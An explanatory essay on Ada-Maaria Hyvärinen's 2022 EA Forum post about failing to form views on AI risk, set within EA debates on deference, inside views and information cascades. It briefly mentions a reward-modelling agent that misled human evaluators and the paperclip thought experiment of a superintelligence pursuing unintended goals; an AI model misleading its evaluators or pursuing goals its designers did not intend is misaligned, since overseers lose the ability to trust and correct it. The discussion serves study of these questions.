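# Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen's 2022 post and the effective altruism debate about deferring on AI risk

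## Deferring and inside views before April 2022

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen is a Finnish data scientist who volunteers as an event organiser for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. In April 2022 she published "How I failed to form views on AI safety" on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site. The post describes her attempts over several years to decide what she thought about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Members of the movement had already been debating for some time the related question of whether non-experts should trust the people who study this danger or work out their own reasons for believing in it.

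### Deference and its opposites

Deference means holding a belief mainly because people one judges more reliable hold it. EA members usually contrast it with having an inside view, a conclusion that a person reaches through a model and argument they understand themselves. Someone with an inside view on AI risk could argue from ordinary premises about the world that the problem is worth working on, without relying on anyone else's authority at any step.

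Forecasters use the phrase differently. The EA Forum's topic page *Inside vs. outside view* explains their sense with the example of a team designing an academic curriculum. To predict how long the job will take, a forecaster can study this curriculum and this team (the inside view) or look up how long earlier teams took to design similar ones (the outside view). Neither method has much to do with trusting people. But people mixed the two senses, and Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, asked everyone to drop both terms. He had heard people say "outside view" when they meant deferring to a large group, such as the respondents to an expert survey, and "inside view" when they meant deferring to the few people they trusted most.

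One of the replacements Kokotajlo recommended was "independent impression", which means what a person would believe from their own evidence and reasoning, setting aside other people's opinions. The term goes back to the early days of the blog Overcoming Bias, where, according to the EA Forum's page *Independent impression*, a commenter complained that there was no accepted word for a person's opinion before they factor in everyone else's. The corresponding term "all-things-considered view" means what the person believes once they count those other opinions as evidence.

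In *Independent impressions*, Michael Aird (2021) distinguished an independent impression from an all-things-considered view. An independent impression can draw on other people's reasons for a belief, but not on the mere fact that they hold it. Aird's own impression was that an inescapable dystopia might be more likely than human extinction. Few people who had thought hard about such risks agreed, so his all-things-considered view was closer to theirs, and he used that view to choose his research and career. He still thought his independent impression was worth reporting, because a community whose members report only their adjusted opinions can become too certain and too uniform.

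### The case for modesty

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that other people's opinions should almost entirely determine what a person believes. Epistemic modesty is the view that people should give their own opinions little extra weight against those of equally or better informed people. Lewis, who was then researching catastrophic biological risks, defended a strong form, in which a person's own conviction counts for no more than that of any one other person equally well placed to judge.

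His main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. They have told each other everything they noticed about a tree, but Adam still puts the probability that it is an oak at 0.8 and Beatrice puts it at 0.4. An outsider, Oliver, knows only these two numbers and that the pair are equally reliable. Oliver should say 0.6, since he has no reason to favour either of them, and over thousands of such trees he will make smaller errors this way than by leaning towards one side. Adam and Beatrice know everything Oliver knows about their reliability, so they should say 0.6 too. Adam should not move back towards 0.8 because he finds the shape of the leaves convincing, since he already took the leaves into account when he reached 0.8 and would be counting them twice.

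If people's guesses scatter independently around the truth, the error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of guessers, so ten people cut it by a factor of about three and a hundred by a factor of ten. Where the others know more than oneself, Lewis thought even averaging gave one's own view too much weight, much as it would be a mistake to adjust an atomic clock's reading towards a sundial's. In practice, he advised finding the group of people most expert on the question, believing them if they agree, and having little confidence in any answer if they are split, whatever one makes of the arguments.

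Lewis addressed several objections. One was that most epistemologists reject strong modesty, so a modest person should apparently reject it too. He answered by exempting modesty from its own rule, which he admitted was inelegant. The most damaging objection, which he credited partly to the engineer Eric Drexler, concerns the choice of experts. Suppose someone in the early 1940s wanted to know whether a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones was possible. Explosives experts would probably have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Choosing the physicists required recognizing that the question was about physics, which already takes some understanding of the subject. Lewis granted that sorting out such cases starts to look like inside-view reasoning. He still thought modesty could help, because one can ask whether the two groups have talked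 and which of them changed its mind afterwards.

AI risk is a hard case of this kind. The experts might be the people who build machine learning systems, people with a good record in forecasting, or the much smaller group who study how AI could cause a catastrophe. Many in that last group chose the subject because they already found the danger credible, and a newcomer who discounts their opinion for this reason needs some way to decide by how much. The argument about Adam and Beatrice still holds once it is settled who counts as an equal, but a person needs to know something about AI risk to defer well on it.

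### Copies that pass for evidence

The square-root gain also depends on independent guesses, and modest people's guesses aren't independent, because they adjust them towards other people's. Lewis recognised this problem. Suppose Beatrice follows his advice and moves from 0.4 to 0.6, while stubborn Adam stays at 0.8. Charlie, who starts at 0.4, then averages his number with theirs and also gets 0.6. The three original judgements, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, average 0.53. Charlie's figure is higher because Adam's opinion affects it both directly and through Beatrice's revised estimate, which gives Adam too much weight.

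When people copy one another's beliefs and then count the copies as separate evidence, the result is an information cascade. An invented example gives an idea of the size of the error. Three people start at even odds on some claim. The first has a piece of evidence that is three times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false, so her odds go to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The second has no evidence of his own, trusts the first, and also says 75%. The third hears two people say 75%, takes them for independent, and multiplies:

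3 × 3 = 9, or odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

A fourth person who made the same mistake with all three would multiply 3 by 3 by 9 and get odds of 81 to 1, or nearly 99%, even though there is still only one piece of evidence and it supports 75%.

Deference can slow a group down even without any miscounting of this sort. Under *In defence of epistemic modesty* a later commenter described unpublished simulations of a crowd guessing the weight of a cow, one person after another, each using the rule

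guess = *D* × (crowd average so far) + (1 − *D*) × (own observation).

The higher the commenter set *D*, the share of deference, the more slowly the crowd converged on the true weight. In the extreme case, where *D* is 1, everybody repeats what the first person said.

Lewis's remedy was to separate the two beliefs that Aird later wrote about, an independent impression and a belief adjusted for other people's views. In the example with the odds, the second person should say that his independent impression is still 50% and that he has moved to 75% only because of the first. The third then counts only one piece of evidence and stops at 75%. Lewis thought that the independent impression was usually more useful to publish, and that the adjusted belief was mostly for one's own decisions. He used the same distinction to answer the worry that a community of modest people would never discover anything,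 because somebody can pursue an unpopular theory and argue for it in earnest while admitting that it is probably wrong. He was less sure that many people could do this. He also complained that the movement was too quick to overrule outside specialists while showing "fawning obeisance" to a small set of its own thought leaders.

### Knowing which steps one takes on trust

In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, Buck Shlegeris (2020) was more interested in whether people notice that they are deferring than in how much they should defer. Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, had accepted the case for his field years earlier because of a short argument that superintelligence would be a very big deal, that nobody knows how to choose a good goal for one, and that perhaps someone should try to find out. He later saw that this argument assumed a lot. AI might gain power gradually, which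 would make sudden extinction less likely. Some other drastic technology might arrive first. It might also be too early to do useful safety work on machines whose design nobody yet knows. He thought all these objections had good answers, but he had not known the answers when he was persuaded.

Shlegeris wrote that he had a proof sketch at the time. A sketch conveys the general reason why a result should hold, without taking care of every detail as a mathematical proof does. He saw nothing wrong with acting on a sketch, but a person who mistakes it for a proof may repeat the argument where it does not apply, or fail to recognise a counterargument that ought to change their mind.

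Shlegeris borrowed his advice from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician who wants to test a proof's overall structure before filling in the details can write "sorry" in place of any missing step, and Lean will accept that step and check the rest. Shlegeris wanted people to treat their beliefs about doing good the same way, by writing out the argument, breaking it into smaller claims, and knowing where the "sorrys" are. One of these may well be "because Nick Bostrom says so", after the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. People can keep the same beliefs after doing this, but they will have a better idea of what news should change their minds.

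Shlegeris described two ways a community can get this wrong. People may be too embarrassed to say that an argument doesn't persuade them, so its flaws go unnoticed. Or they may look down on anyone who believes something because a person they trust does. He suspected the movement was moving towards the first. Most members of his student group at Stanford in 2015 had been sceptical of what EA organisations thought, but he no longer had that impression when he talked to student groups in 2020, though he hedged the comparison.

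Shlegeris also wrote that EA members generally have better opinions the longer they have been around. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that veterans will have worse opinions than newcomers on any question the movement gets systematically wrong, and that nobody inside will notice because everyone shares the mistake. AI risk was one of his examples. If the danger is small, people who have been in the movement longer will tend to have worse judgement about it. Shlegeris answered that he had been speaking of averages. Ngo's broader point was that the discussion had been about deferring to other EA members, as if they were the only people with good opinions. It is hard to see how counting the "sorrys" in one's own argument would help if everyone available to fill them in has the same blind spot.

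### The pressure to have an inside view

By early 2022 some newcomers had the opposite problem. In *How I formed my own views about AI safety*, Neel Nanda (2022) recalled being told as he entered the field that he needed an inside view, and should not work on something just because cleverer people cared about it. He took this to mean that he had to work out for himself, before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which line of research was best, or he might commit to the wrong one. Since capable researchers contradicted one another, he thought he would have to solve something that most of them must be getting wrong. The stress nearly made him give up on the field for quantitative finance, a safe alternative that he knew he would enjoy.

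Nanda got through this mostly by deciding that less was at stake than he had thought. He took a year out to do three internships in safety research, reasoning that he could always go back to finance. He then joined the AI company Anthropic to work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. A researcher at OpenAI had told Nanda that he had formed his inside views gradually on the job, and Nanda found that he did too.

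He then asked what an inside view is good for, and came up with four reasons:

- **Truth.** Thinking for oneself might lead to more accurate beliefs. Nanda was mostly unconvinced, since he could easily find people who were smarter than he was and had thought about a problem for longer, and could average their opinions.
- **Community epistemics**, meaning how well the group as a whole forms its beliefs. Independent thinkers may spot what others miss, and they help prevent cascades. He accepted this but would give it at most 5% of his effort.
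- **Motivation.** It is hard to work on something one does not believe in. He called this a fact about his own psychology, and for him it mattered most.
- **Research quality.** A researcher makes many small decisions a day, and needs a picture of why the work matters to make them well.

Nanda ranked the reasons "motivation > research quality = impact >> community epistemics", where "impact" seems to mean the first reason, having true beliefs about what to work on. A commenter thought he had put community epistemics too low, because the published case for AI safety had been thin two years earlier and had improved as more people wrote down their own versions. Nanda replied that the benefit might look small when divided among everyone who had tried, though he was not confident of this.

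His treatment of truth is more doubtful than his ranking suggests. Elsewhere in the post, he advised readers to ask how much feedback an expert gets from the world, and said he would disagree more readily with moral philosophers than with algebraic geometers, whose proofs either work or fail. By that test, experts on AI catastrophe are poor candidates for easy deference. Nobody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at human level or above), so no event had yet shown which of them were wrong about it.

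Nanda's more original argument concerns research quality. He imagined a world with ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things. A newcomer's all-things-considered view should give each of them 10%, but the newcomer will get much more research done by picking one at random, adopting that person's views completely and working on their agenda, even if only one of the ten is right. This assumes, though Nanda didn't say so, that concentrating effort produces disproportionately more research. If a tenth of a person's effort produced a tenth of the results, dividing their time among all ten agendas would guarantee a tenth of a career's work on the correct one. Committing to one agenda would give a 10% chance of a whole career's work on the correct one, which has the same expected value. But if a tenth of the effort produced only a fiftieth of the results, committing to one agenda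 would be five times better in expectation. Such disproportionate returns seem realistic for most research, so a person can have good reason to work within a view they think is probably false.

Nanda also denied that thinking for oneself and deferring are separate activities. His own beliefs had begun as little more than "smart people think this matters" and grown into a fairly technical story about how training might give a neural network goals its designers did not intend. Even that story relied on assumptions he took from others, such as that AGI would arrive. The slides for *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety*, a talk that covers the same ground, describe this process as zooming in. They split the claim that reducing the risk from AGI is valuable into four: that AGI will probably arrive within 50 years, that by default it would be inclined to cause a catastrophe, that it would succeed,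 and that something people can do today makes this less likely. Each of these can be split further, though some parts of the argument always remain black boxes.

Nanda thought people could act without an inside view, and that most have to. A doctorate is in effect several years of training to form an inside view on one narrow topic, and he thought the question of whether AGI threatens human survival was harder than most thesis topics. He said he was still very confused after more than a year of full-time safety research. He had tried hard to form his own views, then made his big decisions largely by deferring. He thought an engineer or a research assistant could do good work by finding someone they trusted and following that person's advice, and should not feel guilty about it. He also told people who run EA groups that it was "totally fine" for them to have no inside view on hard technical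 questions like AI safety, since their job was to help other people form one.

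## What Hyvärinen reported in April 2022

Hyvärinen, whose EA Forum profile describes her as "confused about AI safety", helped run the kind of group Nanda had in mind, but was uneasy about having no view of her own. She had a master's degree in machine learning and had used it at work for five years, so she could hardly call the subject beyond her. *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, posted on 17 April 2022, ends without her reaching a view. The EA Forum's *AI skepticism* page lists it as a 40-minute read. Hyvärinen warned readers that she had had little contact with AI safety professionals. The "AI safety enthusiasts" she describes are mostly EA members who thought the subject mattered a lot and might be considering a career in it.

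A conversation at her local EA career club prompted Hyvärinen to write. She and two friends had moved from talking about work to talking about AI safety, and she asked why people believed that anyone could build a safe AI system. One friend thought she meant that AI would destroy humanity within decades and that nobody could do anything about it. She didn't think that, but she couldn't explain what she did think. The next day she texted the friend about a strange feeling, different from ordinary disagreement, that she had almost every time she tried to understand AI safety. She then started writing to find out what the feeling was.

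### Reasons not to decide

At university, Hyvärinen had learned that AI was statistics and programming, and that its real dangers were biased data, military and surveillance uses, and lost jobs. Warnings about AI destroying humanity mostly amused her, but she was annoyed when an astronomer in a newspaper put the likelihood at "0–10%", because 0% and 10% are quite different.

Hyvärinen joined her university's EA club in 2018, the year she started work as an AI developer. In 2019 another member, a philosophy student, recommended *Superintelligence* and the papers of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. She looked up Christiano and found *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which seemed to her like a list of ordinary good practices, such as choosing sensible reward functions and representative data. She assumed that companies would solve these problems anyway because they needed to. She soon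 gave up on *Superintelligence*, and announced at the next meeting that she would worry about people misusing AI, for example in military drones. Nobody questioned this. She later admitted that she had done nothing about misuse either, and that the danger of misuse did not rule out other dangers.

Next she said she didn't know enough to have an opinion. She could have learned more by reading, but she didn't much want to read that much about something a few people in a "nice discussion club" found interesting. Looking back, she thought she had claimed ignorance on purpose so she could agree with most of EA without having to say she disagreed about AI.

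The excuse became less convincing as she became more involved. People around her were trying to prevent a catastrophe, and she already worked in AI, so she thought perhaps she ought to help. She now told herself that she was the wrong person to do so, whether or not the risk was real. She found support for this in advice from the career organisation 80,000 Hours. Some of that advice aimed to bring ten or twenty people worldwide into a field, and she took one episode of its podcast to mean that AI safety work required a doctorate from a particular group at a top university. A computer science student in her club had heard the same episode and concluded that a motivated person didn't need a doctorate.

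Hyvärinen also had a theory that the AI in EA writing sounded so unlike the AI she worked with because the word had two meanings. At work, AI was neat but limited, and it depended on having the right training data. In EA writing, it was powerful and dangerous, and only a shortage of computing power seemed to hold it back. If these were two different things, her work gave her no grounds to object when people worried about the second kind, and no skills to offer them. She gave up the strict version of this theory when she saw an advertisement for a machine learning bootcamp for people interested in AI safety. Participants would learn PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and the programme looked a lot like her daily work.

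Her last diversion was to other threats to human survival. AI risk seemed overhyped to her, while a deadly disease escaping from a laboratory seemed quite likely, though she was no biologist. Then she noticed with some alarm that she found these threats likely only where she had no expertise. She thought some virologists might privately feel about pandemics as she felt about AI. She wondered whether people believed only in the catastrophes they didn't understand, an idea she had dropped by the time she wrote the post. But AI was the one risk she was equipped to examine for herself.

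### The people who were listening to her

By 2021 Hyvärinen was spending many hours organising EA Finland, where AI safety often came up. Several people told her they had doubts about AI safety but weren't qualified to judge. One said they now took AI risk less seriously because Hyvärinen, who knew about AI, didn't seem to think it was important. The same person added that a mutual friend who also knew about AI thought the risk was extremely important, then dropped the question because they weren't interested in machine learning. Another, with no technical background, found it interesting that somebody who worked in AI was so sceptical.

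By Lewis's standards these people were behaving sensibly, because they knew little about the subject and looked for someone who knew more. But they took Hyvärinen's doubts for a professional's judgement, when the doubts were largely a reluctance to make one. She knew what machine learning systems could do at the time, which is some evidence, but she hadn't finished the best-known book arguing the other side. Lewis's remedy for information cascades is for people to report their independent impressions separately, which would not have helped much here because she had no settled impression to report. Her listeners could have found this out only by asking how she had arrived at her doubts.

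A friend outside EA, a researcher in algorithms, asked Hyvärinen for reading on AI risk. He read *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*, a book on the same danger by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He found the first "a bit nuts". He thought Russell was clearly no madman, but the machine learning professor at their university did not share Russell's worry, and the friend couldn't see why. He decided to stay out of the debate. Like the people choosing between explosives experts and physicists in Lewis's example, he had no good way to choose between two kinds of authority.

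All this persuaded Hyvärinen that she could no longer use ignorance as an excuse. People were listening to what she called her "hesitant rambling", and if the risk was real, she might be driving them away from the issue. She resolved to read until she understood why so many EA members were worried, which might either convince her or show her exactly where she disagreed.

### Reading, asking and taking a course

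Trying to read *Superintelligence* again in 2021 made her take AI risk "way less seriously". Bostrom seemed to her to put almost no limits on what technology could do. She particularly disliked a proposal for giving an AI good values by having it approximate the values of superintelligent AIs that aliens elsewhere in a multiverse might have built. Bostrom presented this as easier to implement than a more ideal method, but to her it appeared to involve simulating all of physics, which did not sound easy. After that she had trouble taking even the more sensible parts seriously, though she thought the book explained well why the obvious solutions would fail. She found one sentence on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, more convincing than the whole book. It suggested that civilisation's future might depend on people writing code that "works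 correctly on the first deploy".

Hyvärinen liked *Human Compatible* much better. Russell started with existing systems such as recommendation engines, explained what they still lacked, and used equations that "were actually math". She concluded that AI safety was not "random nonsense" and that people could approach it in meaningful ways, though the field still seemed very far from any method she knew.

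Friends in the group sent her links, which rarely settled anything and sometimes left her less convinced. It took her a long time to think of asking what they had read before they were convinced. The most common answer was that they had always thought AI was important and had started reading for that reason. If so, the texts they sent her hadn't changed their minds either, which makes it less surprising that the texts didn't change hers.

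She then joined AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), an online reading and discussion course from EA Cambridge. She had asked for a discussion group with at least one other person from industry, but didn't get one. So she used the course's chat to look for people who had worked in machine learning before they took up AI safety, and asked what had convinced them. She wrote in a comment under *How I failed to form views on AI safety* that she had messaged five people. One didn't answer, and she left out another who had taken up AI safety before machine learning. The other three all named *Superintelligence* as a deep influence.

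This surprised her, and she wondered whether the book was a good introduction after all. Three people are too few to settle that, and she had found them all on an AI safety course, where she was unlikely to meet anyone whom the book had put off. She and the algorithms researcher both had technical backgrounds, and the book had persuaded neither of them. To find out how often it convinces people who know machine learning, she would have had to ask readers who had not taken such a course.

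The organisers' figures suggest that many people were already willing to work on AI safety when they joined the course. BlueDot Impact's later count, *2022 AI alignment course impact*, found that 18 of the 342 people given places in 2022 were working in the field at the time, and that 123 were by 2024. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in it. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot Impact believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. That is a substantial effect on careers, but it is little evidence of how the course affected people who came with doubts like Hyvärinen's.

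Forming a view this way also took a lot of time. In her history of the Finnish group, *EA Finland* (2023), Hyvärinen recalled that eight of about twenty active organisers took the course in the winter of 2022, each spending five to seven hours a week on it, and that the group organised much less during the course.

### An "AI safety compatible" self

Hyvärinen found the course hard to take part in. She caught herself sorting the readings into "trivially true" and "irrelevant, not how anything works", and wished she could enjoy them as the other participants seemed to. She said little at first but talked more over the weeks, and her EA friends stopped telling her to read more and started encouraging her to write her thoughts down. The course seemed to be working, but after each meeting she felt relieved, as if she had got away with something without anyone noticing.

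The relief made her realise that she was no longer taking part as herself but speaking in what she called a "me but AI safety compatible" mode. In this mode she used the right slang, referred to things she had read, compared machine learning with human learning without hesitation, and talked about AI safety as something "we" should work on. She could plausibly have had all these traits, and she thought people in the field would like her better for them. The mode was also useful because enthusiasts might not have wanted to deal with her uncertainty all the time. But while in it she could hardly reach her own intuitions, so a good argument changed only the opinions she held in that mode.

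Nanda had made a superficially similar suggestion, that a newcomer adopt one researcher's views completely and work within them. Someone who does this deliberately can still say how likely they think those views are to be right. Hyvärinen had fallen into her way of thinking without choosing it, and was losing track of what she thought outside it.

She found other people's reasoning equally hard to understand. She often couldn't tell whether she disagreed with the enthusiasts, because she didn't know what they were assuming. Nobody mentioned how accurate a hypothetical system would need to be, or where its data would come from. When she asked what a term meant, the person using it was sometimes unsure. The course materials described an AI system as "deceiving" its developers in a case where she would have said that human evaluators were bad at labelling images. If she told someone she had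 already read the article they were recommending, they might give up and say it was fine for people to have different views, so she still didn't know what they had found convincing in it.

She suspected that some people sent links because they were afraid of saying something wrong. She wanted someone to set aside "expert opinions" and tell her clearly what they currently believed, and then perhaps she could do the same. In Shlegeris's terms, she was asking for their proof sketches with the "sorrys", the steps not yet proved, left in.

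She considered the explanations people might give for why she differed from the enthusiasts, and believed none of them. One was that she lacked mathematical ability, but she could name 15 people she knew who were better at mathematics, and only one of them was interested in AI safety. Another was that she couldn't care about abstract things, but saving the world sounded very motivating to her.

### Afraid of both answers

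Hyvärinen also had reasons to avoid finding out whether AI safety was crucial. If it turned out to be, then nearly everyone she worked with, and everyone who had taught her about AI, was wrong about it, and most of her friends outside EA would probably stop taking her seriously. Even so, she thought this would be easier to live with than the opposite result. The field had money, people she admired worked in it, and her skills were in demand there. She thought she would have been better off emotionally if she could have pressed a button to become convinced "on a deep rational understanding level".

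The other answer, that AI risk was not a priority, frightened her more. It would mean that a movement founded on reason and evidence had made an enormous mistake, and was making it worse as the field grew. She would have to wonder what else the movement had got wrong. Each time she dealt with another member, she would have to choose between hiding her opinion and risking their cooperation. She thought she might leave EA altogether, which she didn't want to do because she liked the movement and her friends in it.

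Hyvärinen asked her friends whether they would stay friends with her if she decided that she didn't know, didn't want to spend more time finding out, and would therefore treat AI safety as unimportant by default. They talked for a few hours. Her friends said that they would, and that they would still want her in the group, at least unless she started actively working against AI safety. They wouldn't be very surprised, since they thought many people had fuzzy opinions on the subject. Hyvärinen concluded that the demand for a coherent opinion came mostly from herself. Her friends' answer did not address her other fear, that EA's methods had failed.

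### What she did believe

Hyvärinen reported that she had failed to form views, but she did hold several fairly definite ones. She didn't think anyone could rule out a risk from AI. In her experience it was hard to get even narrow systems to do what she wanted, and she would not have boarded a spaceship steered by a machine learning model. Working out "what humans want" and building it into a machine seemed harder still to her.

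She also rejected the idea that a system would develop good values by itself once it was intelligent enough. Her university's most popular online course used the standard example of a superintelligent machine whose owners ask it for paper clips, and taught that such a machine would realise its owners didn't want the whole Earth turned into a paper clip factory. Hyvärinen had once been unsure what to make of this, but she could now explain that it was wrong because being able to work out what people mean does not by itself give a machine any reason to act on it.

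However, she was fairly sure that deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, would not lead to AGI on its own. She called this a gut feeling, and had held it before she read Russell, who agreed with her. This view helps explain the misunderstanding at the career club. Her doubt that anyone could make a powerful AI safe implied a coming catastrophe only if powerful AI was coming, which she also doubted.

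The body of *How I failed to form views on AI safety* never uses the words "defer" or "inside view", and Hyvärinen did not argue for or against either approach. But she had tried much of what people who recommend inside views ask for, and still could not say how much AI risk mattered. She did not adopt the conclusion of the people who studied it either. There were authorities on both sides, since her professors and colleagues knew machine learning and were mostly unworried. She ended up with little confidence in any answer, which is roughly what Lewis advised when experts are split, but she regarded it as a failure.

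Unlike Nanda, she was also unwilling to act while still confused. She thought that people who try to do good without knowing what they are doing may cause a lot of damage, so until she knew how important AI safety was, she would let herself care only about estimating its importance. She wondered whether this was just risk aversion, and whether the real difference between her and the enthusiasts was their attitude to uncertainty. Meanwhile, she planned to ask her old professor about the paper clip passage, look into where estimates of catastrophic risk came from, and find someone patient enough to talk with her until she no longer needed the "compatible" mode. In May 2022, she recounts in *EA Finland*, she became one of the group's four part-time employees, responsible for career advice.

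## Replies to the post and other accounts of doubt

Readers left more than 70 comments under *How I failed to form views on AI safety*. Several discussed a question Hyvärinen raised near the end, whether she should stay undecided and do something else.

### Whether she needed a view

Geoffrey Irving, a senior AI safety researcher, thought Hyvärinen should work on something other than AI safety. He saw plenty of other important work, inside and outside EA, that she could do without first settling whether AI risk was real. He didn't think her indecision was a problem for an organiser either, since she could tell people that she had thought about the subject a fair amount and reached no satisfactory conclusion. He added that she could also say a senior AGI safety person had given her permission not to have a view.

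One reader thought Irving's remark sounded "cultish" and asked why anybody would need permission from someone senior to think anything. Irving explained that he had meant it as a joke she could use if anyone asked why she wasn't deferring to others, since she would be citing an authority to justify not deferring. The reader accepted this and added "I don't have a sense of humor" to the original comment.

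Another reader disagreed with the advice itself. Many people who know machine learning well don't work on safety, either because the arguments haven't convinced them or because they haven't examined them properly. Hyvärinen had examined them and described her reactions more carefully than anyone else this reader had come across. If she kept going, she might find assumptions that AI safety people hadn't stated, or a flaw in their case, and either would be useful.

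The commenter Linch thought Irving's advice was probably best for Hyvärinen and for the world, but was a little sad about it. Linch remembered an earlier EA in which people attacked each other's priorities much more aggressively, and thought members had since become more tolerant of their differences. Irving replied that Hyvärinen had already spent a lot of time on the question, and that after some amount of effort nobody should be sad that the arguing has stopped.

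Hyvärinen thanked Irving for the permission but declined to use it yet. She wrote that AI was still her best chance of understanding any threat to human survival in detail, which she needed to do to compare causes. When another commenter asked why she was bothering to form a personal view, she added that it annoyed her not to understand why people in her own movement were convinced. That commenter, who had an academic background in machine learning, suspected that the case was hard to understand because it was a collection of fuzzy arguments, none of them definitive, that persuade people who already share the intuitions behind them.

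Irving and the reader who disagreed with him were mostly answering different questions. Irving was asking what Hyvärinen needed to live and work sensibly, and Nanda had already told group organisers much the same thing. The other reader was asking what everyone else could learn from her. That benefit falls under community epistemics. Nanda put little of his own effort into that area, but it may deserve more from someone who has relevant training and doesn't already agree.

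A commenter named Caleb was convinced of AI risk but had nearly the same difficulty. He had accepted the argument of *Superintelligence* almost at once, then noticed at two EA conferences how much he was relying on intuitions he could barely explain. The more he learned, the less he felt he had principled inside views on which research mattered or when powerful AI would arrive. He realised that he was deferring to a weighted average of EA members he respected, which came naturally to him but also seemed "kind of bad". He suggested that Hyvärinen had the opposite intuition, that AI was less of a big deal, and also lacked clear reasons for it. She agreed, and thought her job had a lot to do with it. She was paid to estimate whether current technology could solve a client's problem, and in that work it is better to err on the side of caution.

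Caleb therefore worried that if intuitions decide who believes speculative arguments, people without the usual intuitions would struggle to defend their doubts and might gradually leave, even when their intuitions are sound. The remaining members would then agree with one another for reasons that have little to do with the evidence, and a newcomer who averaged their opinions, as Caleb did, would mainly learn what kind of person stays in the community.

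Another commenter kept the two kinds of belief separate, as Aird had recommended. This person's own model gave roughly a 10% chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next century, provided nothing else caused one first. But the commenter made decisions as if the risk were higher, because many intelligent people they respected were more worried.

### Performing scepticism

Oliver Sourbut, who had led a discussion group in the latest run of AGISF, wrote that he had encouraged his participants to be sceptical. Many of the arguments used badly defined terms or were openly speculative, and he thought the field would fail if its founders' opinions shaped everyone else's too strongly. He wondered whether Hyvärinen had missed out on this.

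Hyvärinen replied that everyone she had ever talked to about AI safety would endorse critical thinking, including her own facilitator. Part of the problem was time, since her group of five had an hour and a half to discuss five texts, which left each person a little over three minutes per text. But she thought another problem was more important. A participant can voice doubts because she has them, or because the group expects its members to question everything for themselves and then arrive at roughly the usual conclusions. Hyvärinen called the second "performing skepticism". A facilitator who doesn't know the participant can't tell the two apart, because the questions sound the same.

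Performed scepticism does more harm than silence in one respect. A facilitator who hears nothing may suspect that people are lost. But if participants raise respectable objections, hear the standard answers and seem satisfied, the facilitator will reasonably conclude that the arguments have survived a test. Each participant then looks like an independent check on the case for AI risk, although nobody raised the doubts that might have weakened it. This is close to the miscounting in an information cascade, except that the facilitator is counting performances as evidence.

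Hyvärinen compared the situation to her first year of mathematics. Her professor had noticed that students didn't ask about concepts they hadn't grasped at all, because they didn't understand enough to ask a good question. He told them that "I did not understand anything" would count as a valid question. She recalled that this helped somewhat, though she still often kept quiet. A June 2022 thread on the discussion site LessWrong similarly invited people to ask "dumb questions" about AI safety.

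Sourbut agreed that performing was a terrible failure, and said his sceptical approach was meant to prevent it. In undergraduate mathematics, he wrote, a student who disagrees with the professor is almost always wrong, but AI safety hadn't yet earned that trust. Hyvärinen answered that her lecturers had tried to make students forget that the teacher was more likely to be right. One lecturer told the class that anyone who finished a proof without using all the assumptions had either made a mistake or made a very important discovery. She wanted to give EA newcomers the same confidence but found it hard. When children she taught to program asked whether a program was good, she would ask whether they thought it did what it was supposed to do, and they usually took this for a trick question.

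### The course designer's reply

Richard Ngo, who had objected to Shlegeris's trust in EA veterans, had also designed AGISF. He told Hyvärinen that the field had explained the problem badly, especially to people who work in machine learning, and that he had designed the course mainly out of frustration with this. His default guess was that she remained unconvinced largely because she applied "an usually high level of epistemic rigour", apparently meaning "unusually". Another commenter found this plausible, having known several people who seemed to fit the description and were unconvinced after thinking hard about AI risk.

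Rigour is a generous guess. It might explain why the AGISF readings didn't persuade her, but not the years of excuses before them or her fear of what she might conclude.

Ngo also revised a passage in the course that Hyvärinen had complained about. It concerned reward modelling, which trains an AI system using a learned model of which behaviour people approve of. The old text cited an experiment as an example of an agent "learning to deceive the human evaluator". Ngo rewrote it to say that deliberate deception was probably beyond current agents, and that this agent had learned behaviour "which misled the human evaluator". Both wordings fit what happened in the experiment, but the first also implies that the agent intended to deceive, and Hyvärinen had seen no evidence of that.

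Elsewhere in the discussion, specialists disagreed about one of the books Hyvärinen had read. Ngo found neither *Superintelligence* nor *Human Compatible* very persuasive. He thought *Superintelligence* had too little about machine learning to support such large claims, and *Human Compatible* put too much emphasis on "assistance games", Russell's proposal for machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it from them. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, suspected that Ngo and Russell really disagreed about whether neural networks would lead to AGI. If Shah had shared Russell's doubts that they would, and had to choose an existing research agenda, he would have chosen assistance games.

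Ngo said this wasn't his main disagreement with Russell. He thought assistance games contributed less than 5% of the conceptual work of making AI safe, and probably less than 1%. Shah thought there was about a 50% chance that one of the main objections would make the idea fail, and that those odds would easily justify pursuing it if there were no other objections. Hyvärinen had liked Russell's book and shared his doubts about deep learning. If she had tried to defer to the field on whether his approach was promising, the answer would have depended on whom she asked.

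### Estimates of the risk

Otto Barten, who was convinced of the risk and had met Hyvärinen at an EA conference, asked her to put numbers on it. He divided the risk into three steps and multiplied their probabilities. He admitted that his own figures were "not based on much". Hyvärinen didn't enjoy giving estimates, but thought they would at least let her check later whether she had changed her mind.

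| Step | Hyvärinen | Barten |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 100 years | 1% | 50% |
| Superintelligence, given AGI | 99% | 70% |
| Destruction of humanity, given superintelligence | 80% | 40% |
| All three | 0.8% | 14% |

Barten's total is almost 18 times hers, and the first step accounts for more than the whole gap. If Hyvärinen had accepted his 50% for AGI and kept her other two figures, her total would have been

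0.5 × 0.99 × 0.8 ≈ 0.40,

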